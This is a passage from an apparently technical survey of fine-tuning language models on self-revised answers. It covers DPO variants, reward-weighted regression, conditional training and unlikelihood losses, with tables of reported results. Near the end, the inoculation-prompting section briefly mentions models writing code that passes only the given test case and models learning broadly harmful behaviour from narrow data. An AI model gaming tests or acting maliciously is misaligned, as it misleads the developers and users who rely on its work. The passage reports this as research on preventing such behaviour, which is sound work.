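SFT moved the model's number of headings towards the number in the examples. DPO on pairs that differed by one heading pushed it far past anything in the data, until the model was making nearly every word a heading. The experimenters deliberately made these pairs differ in their number of headings, so a stylistic difference would presumably grow less in pairs that also differ in quality. Still, the result is a warning about pairing drafts with revisions, because thousands of these pairs may differ in the same trivial way. The last row is mildly encouraging for sibling pairs, because a feature that both answers shared hardly changed.

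### Putting the draft on the losing side

Several groups have trained on pairs in which a revision is preferred to its draft. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to avoid any topic its instructions ruled out. A chatbot for applicants to British universities, for example, might be told not to discuss American ones. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote conversations in which the chatbot's last turn broke the rule, then critiqued and rewrote that turn. DPO then used the original as the rejected response and the rewrite as the preferred one. In this method, called Direct Principle Feedback, the revision instruction determines which response is preferred, so no model has to rank them.

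Castricato and colleagues still filtered out conversations in which the original turn didn't mention the forbidden topic or the rewrite did. A failed rewrite would have been a poor match for its original, since both break the rule, but it could have served as the rejected example in a pair with a successful rewrite of the same turn.

The researchers trained two models on data from a set of 162,000 conversations. When instructed to avoid a topic, the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned it in 34% of test conversations before training and 15% afterwards, as graded by GPT-4. GPT-4 itself, given the same instruction, mentioned it in 13%. Without the instruction, the trained model still mentioned the topic 34% of the time, so it had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid those topics in general. The researchers used $\beta = 0.5$ to keep the model's other behaviour close to the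 original, which lowers the exponent in the formula above from 10 to 2.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested whether it helps if the two answers are similar. Their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), has a stronger model improve a draft from the model in training with as few changes as possible, then uses the revision as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. In their example, the revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three. It also adds a mention of Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", so even a light edit can introduce irrelevant differences.

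The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model being trained, GPT-4-turbo as the reviser, and four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. Overlap here is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes between them.

| Dataset | Winner | Loser | Overlap (%) | Edit distance |
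|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Revision of Llama's draft | Llama's draft | 43 | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39 | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | 18 | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | Stronger model's own answer | Llama's answer | 24 | 1,607 |

Stronger Preferred is a control. Its winners also come from a stronger model, but that model wrote them from scratch, so they differ from the losers in many more ways.

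### Anchored losses

A preference pair records only that the winner is better than the loser, so the winner may still be worse than what the model already writes. If a model usually writes answers that score 9 out of 10, and the winner scores 8 and the loser 6, making the winner more likely can make the model worse. This was a concern with the off-policy dataset because about 80% of its winners came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

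D'Oosterlinck and colleagues responded with a family of losses called anchored preference optimization (APO). Write $r_w = \beta\Delta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta(y_l)$, so that DPO's margin is $r_w - r_l$. The two main versions are

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l),$$

$$L_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

APO-zero raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, and the strength of each push depends only on how far that answer's probability has already moved. DPO's push on the winner nearly disappears once the margin between the two answers is large, even if the margin comes entirely from the loser's fall. In APO-zero, a winner whose probability has barely moved still gets the full push. The loss is KTO applied to pairs, with the average drift $z_0$ replaced by zero. APO-zero suits pairs whose winner is better than the model's usual answers.

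APO-down always pushes the loser down. Its loss has one term that pushes the winner down and another that pushes it up, and these cancel exactly at the start of training, when both rewards are zero. As the loser falls, the upward push weakens, so the winner is pushed down too, though less than the loser. This suits winners that are worse than the model's usual answers but still better than the losers.

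They trained on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, a paired version of KTO, SFT on the winners, APO-zero and APO-down. Each run lasted 18 passes over the data, with a saved checkpoint after each pass. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, in its June and August 2024 versions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 41.45% and 40.5%. The table gives the best gain of any checkpoint, in points, for June and then August:

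| Objective | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Stronger Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.55 / 5.05 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −5.00 / −3.10 |
| Paired KTO | 2.15 / 4.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.00 / 4.05 | −1.20 / 2.25 |
| SFT on winners | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.65 / 4.20 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 2.45 / 5.05 |
| APO-zero | 7.65 / 5.95 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 0.80 / 4.65 | −1.70 / −4.85 |
| APO-down | −1.05 / −1.20 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

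CLAIR with APO-zero did best on both versions. Its 7.65-point gain closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, but that figure is for the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by score on the same test. The average gain across checkpoints was 2.93 points. On the August version, CLAIR's lead over the on-policy pairs shrank to 0.6 points, and DPO on CLAIR did nearly as well as APO-zero. On AlpacaEval, which uses a judge model, the on-policy pairs did better (7.63 with APO-down, against 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero). Close pairs with the right loss look good, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on the test and on whether one uses the best checkpoint or the average.

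The comparison with Stronger Preferred is more convincing. Every contrastive loss that gained from CLAIR did worse on Stronger Preferred, usually by several points. SFT went the other way and did better on Stronger Preferred than on CLAIR. The stronger model's own answers were apparently better to imitate than its edits of Llama's answers, but worse to contrast with them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss exploits any difference between winner and loser, and most of the differences in these pairs may have nothing to do with quality. (The published June results for SFT are identical for CLAIR and the on-policy dataset, down to the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

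The CLAIR result also seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that similar answers cause likelihood displacement. The choice of loss probably explains much of the apparent conflict. On held-out pairs, DPO at first behaved like APO-zero and later like APO-down, with falling rewards. APO-zero kept the winner's reward higher, much as an added SFT term does in other work. A developer who pairs revisions with their drafts would therefore do better with a loss that keeps the winner's reward from falling.

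CLAIR's losing answers are all drafts, not failed revisions. A much stronger model wrote the revisions, and no filter checked them. The experiment therefore supports pairing a good revision with its draft, but it doesn't test rejected revisions. The on-policy dataset is closer to sibling pairs, because one model wrote both answers under the same conditions and a judge ranked them. Training on that dataset improved the model with every loss, measured at the best checkpoint, whereas training on CLAIR produced anything from the best result to a small decline, depending on the loss.

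APO-down looks like the natural choice for pairs in which a poor draft is preferred to a worse revision, as in the wifi example, because it makes both answers less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest scoring each pair with a reward model and using the scores to choose the loss.

### Finding the faulty step

A rejected answer is usually partly right. A maths solution may contain five sound steps before its first mistake, and standard DPO can lower the probability of all five.

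Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied the problem on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They had GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then sampled more solutions from the fine-tuned models and checked the final answers to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. DPO on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions did no better than SFT, and did worse as the number of problems grew. Tuning $\beta$ didn't fully prevent the decline.

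They attribute this to credit assignment, i.e. working out which steps deserve credit or blame. Training on an ordinary pair favours every step of the correct solution, even useless ones, and counts against every step of the incorrect solution, including sound ones. In one of their examples, a solution works out how much more money a girl needs for a $100 wallet. It reaches the right answer but needlessly doubles the price to $200 along the way, which the final-answer check doesn't detect.

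To locate the mistake, they estimated how likely the model was to recover after each step. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer from the first $i$ steps. The advantage of step $i$ is the change it makes to that chance:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

The model generates several completions from each point, and the share that succeed is an estimate of $Q_i$. Setlur and colleagues counted a success if any of five completions was correct, so $Q = 1-(1-p)^5$ if one completion succeeds with probability $p$. Small slips therefore get a high $Q$, and mistakes that ruin a solution get a low one. For example, $Q$ is 0.83 for a slip that the model recovers from 30% of the time and 0.10 for one that it recovers from 2% of the time.

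Setlur and colleagues took eight incorrect solutions to each problem and cut each one off after the first step with the lowest $Q$, so the steps after that point played no part in training. They then paired each truncated solution, as the loser, with a correct solution to the same problem, as the winner. In an idealised version, the winner and loser also share every step before the mistake. The researchers proved that DPO on such pairs, if sampled according to advantage, has the same optimum as supervised training that weights each step by $\exp(A_i/\beta)$.

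Training on these pairs matched SFT on about eight times as many synthetic problems, while training on the model's own correct solutions matched SFT on about twice as many. The eightfold figure measures data, not accuracy, and SFT improved slowly with more data. Its error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. At those rates, eight times the data cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The figure also excludes the completions needed to find the mistakes. With five completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 50 completions, so eight solutions need 400.

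The method depends on good estimates of $Q$. If the model usually reaches the right answer despite a useless step, that step gets a high estimate and training reinforces it. On a toy path-finding task, per-step pairs gave no improvement over SFT when the starting model had already memorised its training data. On MATH, Setlur and colleagues got better results by also truncating *correct* solutions at a weak step and using them as losers, even though a final-answer filter had accepted those solutions.

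*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids the search by creating the mistake after a known step. The researchers kept the first few steps of a correct solution and had the model continue from there at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. The temperature started at 1.1 and rose by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a sudden jump produced garbled text. They paired a continuation that reached a wrong answer with the original solution, and mixed these pairs with ordinary ones.

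They applied the loss only to the steps after the branching point. That restriction changes nothing in DPO itself, since identical opening steps cancel anyway. The benefit has to come from having pairs that share an opening. The table compares the method with ordinary DPO on about the same number of pairs, for three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B:

| Starting model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, step-controlled | MATH, DPO | MATH, step-controlled |
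|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Lu and colleagues on GPT-4 solutions | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |

The gains range from 0.3 to 2.2 points. But mistakes made at high temperature may not resemble the ones a model makes in normal use, a problem that rejected revisions don't have.

Comparing the text of a rejected revision with its draft can also help locate the error, and it takes little compute. If the revision turned a correct solution into an incorrect one, the error probably started in the edits. This won't work if the model rewrote the whole solution, in which case the developer still has to generate completions to find the error.

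### How good each answer has to be

Geng and colleagues argue that a model can learn from winning answers that are no better than its own work. Their delta learning hypothesis is that preference training can improve a model beyond the quality of the winning answers, provided that they are better than the losing answers in some informative way.

They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. For each prompt, a small model wrote the winner and an even smaller one wrote the loser. They used model size as the only sign of quality:

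| Winner and loser | Average of the winner's author | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 preference data came from much stronger models, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Pairs of responses from a 3B model and a 1.5B model worked equally well. Even when the preferred responses came from a model 11 points weaker than the one being trained, they raised the trained model's average score by 2 points.

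Another of their experiments is relevant to pairs in which a draft beats a rejected revision. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs with its own answers as winners and a 3B model's answers as losers. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. So a model's own first answer can be a useful winner, though a gain of 0.4 points is small and the losers weren't failed revisions.

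Geng and colleagues give a simplified proof of why this can work. Suppose the model is a vector $\theta_0$ in a classification task, and the ideal model is $\theta^*$. Two teachers, scaled to unit length, have cosine similarities $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$ with the ideal. Training the model to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the teachers. That difference has inner product $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$ with $\theta^*$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The movement also has a component unrelated to the ideal, which does harm if it points in the same direction as the model's existing errors. In high dimensions, most pairs of teachers have errors nearly at right angles to the model's. It is less safe to assume this in self-revision, where the model being trained wrote both answers.

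However, the difference in quality between the winner and the loser has to be big enough. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from seven sizes of Qwen model on a five-point scale, and trained on all 21 pairings of sizes. Performance rose with the average difference in score up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. It also rose with the quality of the winner, but mostly stopped rising once the winner was as good as the model in training. Training on answers from the 72B model over answers from the 32B or the 14B made performance worse. Both winners and losers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the losers were so much better than the model's own answers that DPO was removing good behaviour. Training against a good revision that the filter rejected by mistake could have the same effect.

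Pan and colleagues used the same starting model but reached a conclusion that sounds quite different, that the quality of the winner matters more than the quality of the loser or the gap between them. They used a reward model to sort answers to about 41,600 prompts into five quality levels. Improving the winner from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the loser was always the worst answer. Changing the loser while keeping the best answer as the winner moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. A better winner also widens the gap, so they ran a further test to separate the two effects. Better winners added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was nearly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were identical.

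The results may be compatible. Geng and colleagues found that the gap stops mattering beyond a certain size, and Pan and colleagues' gaps may all have been larger than that. Geng and colleagues also found that better winners help until they match the model's own level, and many of Pan and colleagues' weaker winners may have been below that level. This is a guess, because the two groups scored quality on different scales. If it is right, a rejected revision needs to be clearly worse than its partner, but choosing the worst one available adds little. In the wifi example, the draft at 0.15 and the rejected revision at 0.12 would make a weak pair, because the gap is small and the winner is poor.

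Pan and colleagues also showed that when the losers are fresh, unfiltered answers from the current model and $\beta$ is small, DPO reduces to SFT on the winners plus a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over answers sampled from the model itself, so lowering the probability of a random sample of them moves the model in no particular direction on average. Their experimental results were consistent with this, with an AlpacaEval score of 37.6 using such losers and 35.8 using plain SFT on the same winners.

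Drafts are unfiltered answers of this kind, at least at the start of training. Pairing a revision with its draft may therefore add less to ordinary SFT than it appears to, although CLAIR's gains with APO-zero suggest that it can help when the drafts are fixed and the loss is different. Rejected revisions aren't a random sample, because the filter picked them out as bad. Their gradients don't average to zero, so they can push the model in a consistent direction, which may help or hurt depending on the filter.

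## Weighting or labelling every revision instead of dropping some

DPO pushes a model away from rejected revisions, which harms the model when the rejection was a mistake. Two other methods train on every revision with the ordinary SFT loss, without pushing the model away from any of them. Reward-weighted regression weights each revision according to its score, and conditional training puts a quality label in front of each one. Neither method needs pairs, so a prompt whose revisions all failed can still be used for training.

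### Deriving the weight

Suppose the filter gives each revision a score $r(x,y)$. The developer wants answers that score highly, but doesn't want the model to stray far from $\mu$, the distribution that the revisions came from, because the filter has scored no other text. On a given prompt, the best model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \mu),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving $\mu$. To find that model, define

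$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{W(x)}, \qquad W(x) = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms turns the objective into

$$\beta \log W(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the sum. DPO starts from the same formula for $\pi^*$, with the reference model in place of $\mu$.

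Reward-weighted regression (RWR), which Peters and Schaal introduced for robot control in 2007, trains the model to imitate $\pi^*$ directly. The available revisions come from $\mu$, but weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$ corrects for the difference:

$$L_{\text{RWR}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the hard filtering loss with the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the accept-or-reject switch. Hard filtering is the special case in which accepted revisions score 0 and rejected ones score minus infinity, which gives them weights of $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{-\infty} = 0$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly describes SFT without the failures as a reward-weighted method that gives failures a weight of zero.

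### How much a rejected revision still counts

Suppose a prompt has three revisions, which score 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Their shares of the total weight depend on $\beta$:

| Score | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 35% | 67% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 24% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 32% | 9% | 0.005% |

This is effectively hard filtering at $\beta = 0.1$ and close to plain imitation of every revision at $\beta = 10$. *CAWR* (2025) notes that this whole family of methods converges to plain imitation as the penalty grows.

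The worst revision has a positive weight in every column, so the model imitates it a little and the loss never pushes the model away from it. Its probability may still fall, but only because better-scoring revisions gain more. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), a paper on training image generators, contrasts this kind of weighting with its own method, which gives negative weights to examples that score below average.

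RWR offers little if the filter only accepts or rejects. If the accepted revisions in the thousand-revision example score 1 and the rejected ones score 0, then with $\beta = 0.5$ good revisions have 80% of the total weight, compared with 86% under hard filtering and 60% with no filter. Weighting restores the 120 good revisions that the filter rejected, but it also restores 320 bad ones.

The case for weighting is stronger when scores are graded. With a cut-off at 0.50, hard filtering keeps a revision that scores 0.51 and deletes one that scores 0.49, although no preference model is that precise. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the first revision only 1.2 times the weight of the second.

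### Subtracting a baseline

RWR also favours easy prompts, because their revisions all score well. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, changed the objective from the expected score to the expected improvement over $\mu$. The weight becomes

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - V(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where the baseline $V(x)$ is the average score of answers drawn from $\mu$. The difference $r - V$ is the advantage, and the method is called advantage-weighted regression (AWR). Peng and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the baseline. For self-revision, the average score of the sibling revisions would be a simple substitute.

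All revisions of a prompt have the same baseline, so subtracting it leaves their relative weights unchanged. It changes only how much the prompt counts against other prompts. Here are the total weights of a prompt with four revisions, again scoring 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, with $\beta = 0.5$:

| Accepted, out of four | Hard filtering | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 29.6 | 4.0 |
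| 3 | 3 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

AWR removes most of the tilt towards easy prompts, but it still trains the model to imitate failures when all four revisions fail, as in the last row. Each revision is then average for its prompt and gets a weight of 1, the same as an ordinary SFT example. A developer using AWR on revisions would probably want to leave such prompts out, which still means discarding some data.

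Peng and colleagues report that the baseline greatly improved results on simulated control tasks. They also capped the weights, because an action far better than its baseline could otherwise get a weight large enough to destabilise training. The same could happen with revisions, since at $\beta = 0.1$ one success with a baseline of 0.1 has a weight of about 8,100.

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) rejected AWR for training robots on their own attempts, arguing that it gives much of the data so little weight that it amounts to filtered imitation. They instead trained on all the data and added an input that marked each action as good or bad.

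### Labelling each text

Conditional training works the same way in a language model. A scorer sorts the texts, and the developer puts a control token in front of each to mark it as good or bad. The model trains on all of them with the usual loss, and afterwards it always generates after the "good" token. In the wifi example, the revision that scolds the user and still names the app would follow a "bad" token. Training makes that text more likely after "bad", and the developer hopes that little of this carries over to answers after "good".

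In the ideal case, labelling and hard filtering have the same result. The revisions labelled "good" are the ones hard filtering would keep, including any bad revisions accepted by mistake. A model that learned their distribution perfectly would therefore answer under the "good" label just as a model trained only on those revisions does.

*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects labels to weights. It shows that conditioning on positive feedback solves the penalised problem above when $\beta = 1$ and the score is the logarithm of the probability of positive feedback. A revision that could never get positive feedback therefore scores minus infinity. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) similarly treats alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people want.

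Any advantage over filtering must therefore come from training on limited data. The labelled model uses the same parameters for both labels, so it can pick up facts, vocabulary and reasoning steps from rejected texts as well as accepted ones. It also learns what distinguishes the two groups, and a developer can exaggerate that difference when generating. Amin and colleagues give a formula for this, which for answers to a prompt becomes

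$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x, \text{good})}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right)^{w}.$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives ordinary generation with the "good" label. In the thousand-revision example, if the model had learned the acceptance probabilities perfectly, $w = 2$ would raise the share of good answers from 86% to 96%. It would also exaggerate anything else the filter favours.

### Five methods on a small model

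The main comparison of these methods comes from Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained language models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters and a budget of 3.32 billion tokens, on three tasks:

| Task | Training text | Score to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding offensive language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Probability that the text is toxic, according to a classifier |
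| Avoiding personal information | As above | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character |
| Following Python's style guide, PEP8 | 1.5 million Python files | Violations per character |

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared standard training with five alternatives: filtering, conditional training, reward-weighted regression (RWR), advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of tokens in bad text. Filtering removed whole documents with a poor average score and repeated the rest until the token budget ran out. Conditional training labelled each sentence or line of code separately.

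Korbak and colleagues measured alignment by scoring 4,096 texts from each finished model. They measured general capability by calculating how far each model's output distribution was from that of a much larger model, either GPT-3 or (for code) a version of Codex.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 under standard training to 0.0011. It was the only alternative to standard training on the Pareto frontier in all three tasks, meaning that none of the others did better on alignment without doing worse on capability, or the reverse. Filtering ranked first or second on alignment in every task and beat conditional training on PEP8, but it moved the model furthest from GPT-3 on personal information and from Codex on PEP8. RWR and AWR improved alignment only slightly and reduced capability significantly. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity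 but barely helped on the other two tasks.

Korbak and colleagues also ran ten rounds in which another model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust overall, though unlikelihood training was the most robust on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. Every model kept getting worse with further rounds.

The effect of filtering on capability depends on the measure. Filtering had the largest penalty on PEP8 by the other measure, but it was the only alternative to match standard training on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better than RWR or AWR on HumanEval, but on tests of language understanding it was the closest to standard training or slightly ahead of it.

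The settings in the paper's appendix help explain RWR's poor results, since they still gave bad text substantial weight. On toxicity, RWR used $\beta = 1$ with scores between −1 and 0, so a sentence scored as certainly toxic had 37% of the weight of a clean one. On the other two tasks it used $\beta = 10$, which gave a line with one style violation every ten characters 99% of the weight of a perfect line, so the training was nearly standard. Korbak and colleagues chose $\beta$ by comparing results, and stronger weighting presumably did worse, but the settings they report are a weak test of what RWR can do. In the toxicity runs, RWR and AWR also used batches 16 times larger than the other methods did, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text, which could account for part of the lost capability.

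### From pretraining to revisions

These results may not carry over to self-revision. In pretraining, a document with one offensive sentence may contain facts that appear nowhere else, so deleting it loses knowledge. Rejected revisions contain few facts that are new to the model, because it wrote them itself, but they do contain examples of its mistakes.

The labels were also finer-grained than those most filters provide. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked substantially better with labels on short segments than on longer stretches of text. A filter usually assigns one label to a whole revision, so a "bad" label also covers the revision's sound sentences.

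Another difference is that the same scorers labelled the training text and graded the finished models, so the results show how well each method fits its filter but not what happens when the filter is wrong.

Korbak and colleagues also tried the same methods as fine-tuning, switching models partway through standard training to one of the five alternatives for the remaining tokens. On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a score of 0.0013. The best fine-tuned model scored 0.0018 when the switch came halfway through training, and 0.0023 when it came before the last tenth.

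Adding the two control tokens to an already trained model noticeably reduced both alignment and capability for the first 100 million tokens of training. A set of 10,000 revisions of 500 tokens each has only 5 million tokens in total. A developer with a dataset of that size would do better to write the labels in ordinary words, which the model was already trained on.

### Labels in fine-tuning

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used ordinary words as labels and trained much larger models, with 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model rated each document from 1 to 5, and the rating became a text label from "low" to "high". They compared training with and without labels on three fine-tuning datasets, putting the label in the system message. Labels raised the average benchmark score from 36.5 to 37.7 on the first dataset, 49.2 to 50.0 on the second and 43.7 to 45.4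 on the third.

These gains are small, and labels during fine-tuning may not have caused them. The labelled models started from a checkpoint already trained with labels, which averaged about 53 on a set of general benchmarks, while the unlabelled models started from one that averaged 46.8. Cui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gains were smaller than pretraining gains because curated datasets vary less in quality. Unfiltered revisions should vary more, so labels would help more with them.

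On the third dataset, they also tried rating documents by comparison because the judge's individual ratings tended to bunch together. Each document went through seven comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into scores. This raised the average from 45.4 to 46.1. Sibling revisions probably get similar individual ratings too, so comparing them directly may produce more useful labels.

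None of these fine-tuning experiments compared labelling with filtering. Cui and colleagues made that comparison in continued pretraining on a maths corpus, keeping the labels but training on only the top one, two or three of the five quality levels. Keeping more levels always helped. With the top level alone, performance eventually declined, apparently because the model had seen the same documents too many times. This argument for keeping poor data is weaker for self-revision, because a developer who runs short of accepted revisions can usually generate more, except on hard prompts.

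Asking for the best label doesn't always produce the best answers. The next table shows results after continued pretraining on a maths corpus (for GSM8K and MATH) and a code corpus (for HumanEval and MBPP):

| Label when generating | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
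| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| None | 48.2 | 35.2 | 37.5 | 40.1 |
| Model trained without labels | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

On maths, the model clearly learned what "low" meant. On code, "medium-low" scored higher than "high" by about nine points on one test and ten on the other. Only about 3.5% of the code corpus had the top rating, and Cui and colleagues found those examples stylistically narrow. With the "high" label, the model wrote longer programs and more often imported libraries that the test environment didn't have. In a separate experiment, the same label made it rename functions to sound more professional, so its programs failed tests that called the functions by their original names. Labels on revisions could likewise encode the filter's stylistic bias, so a developer should try the intermediate labels before settling on the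 top one.

### Critiques as labels

Self-revision already produces a richer label than a score, because the model writes critiques. Luo and colleagues trained on all responses, good and bad, with written feedback on each response placed before the prompt. To get a good answer from the trained model, the user supplies the feedback a good answer would receive, for example that the code is correct and efficient. In a second stage, the model generates answers under positive feedback and trains on them with new feedback. In what they call pilot experiments, the method matched or beat both fine-tuning on filtered responses and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. This is the most direct evidence here that labelling can compete with hard filtering in fine-tuning, though the responses weren't revisions.

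Cui and colleagues also tried critiques in place of labels, and the benchmark average rose from 53.1 to 55.7. But they chose the best of 50 critiques to put before the test questions, and the best of only five labels. For a model trained without any feedback, the same search over 50 critiques raised the score from 46.8 to 49.6, a gain just as large. Critiques may therefore have scored higher than labels mostly because more prompts were tried.

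*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong. Bai and colleagues noticed that critiques in self-revision are often wrong. A developer would also need to critique the revision, because the existing critique describes the draft.

Inoculation prompting is a related technique that needs no special label when the model generates text. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning on flawed responses after adding an instruction to each prompt to produce the flaw, such as an instruction to write code that passes only the given test case. The model is then less likely to learn the flaw as its normal behaviour, and the developer leaves the instruction out after training. For a rejected revision, the instruction could be to produce the flaw that made the filter reject it. *Don't Inoculate Everything*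 (2026) applies such instructions only to examples with the unwanted trait and gives clean examples neutral prompts or prompts that rule the trait out, so the prompts work much like "bad" and "good" labels.

The wording of the training prompt matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, experimented on models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training data. It found that calling the assistant "malicious" in the training prompt almost eliminated the behaviour afterwards, while calling it "evil" was much less effective.

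## Lowering the probability of rejected revisions directly

A loss can also lower the probability of a rejected revision without comparing it to anything. The unlikelihood loss does this for each token, and reinforcement learning with a negative reward does it for the whole text. Like KTO, neither method needs an accepted revision paired with the rejected one. The difficulty is knowing when to stop lowering the probability.

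### Two penalties

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) adds a second term to the ordinary SFT loss. If $C_t$ is a set of tokens that the model should not write at position $t$, the extra term is

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. The term is zero when the unwanted tokens have no probability and grows as they become likely. One early use was to stop models repeating themselves. As *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) explains, $C_t$ can then simply contain the tokens already in the text. A rejected revision comes with no such list, so a developer who doesn't know where it went wrong has to penalise every token in it.

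The other penalty comes from REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning. The model generates an answer $y$, the answer receives a reward $R$, and the parameters are updated along $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A reward of +1 gives an ordinary SFT step, and a reward of −1 gives the same step in the opposite direction.

The two penalties press on different tokens. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. This is how hard each method pushes down the logit of a token with probability $p$:

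| Probability of the token | Unlikelihood, $p$ | Negative reward on stored text, $1-p$ | Negative reward on fresh text (average), $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Unlikelihood fades as a token becomes unlikely, so it can't run away. But it presses hardest on the tokens that the model is surest of, and in a rejected revision many of those are ordinary words in a perfectly good sentence. (This may be part of why it worked so unevenly in the pretraining experiments.)

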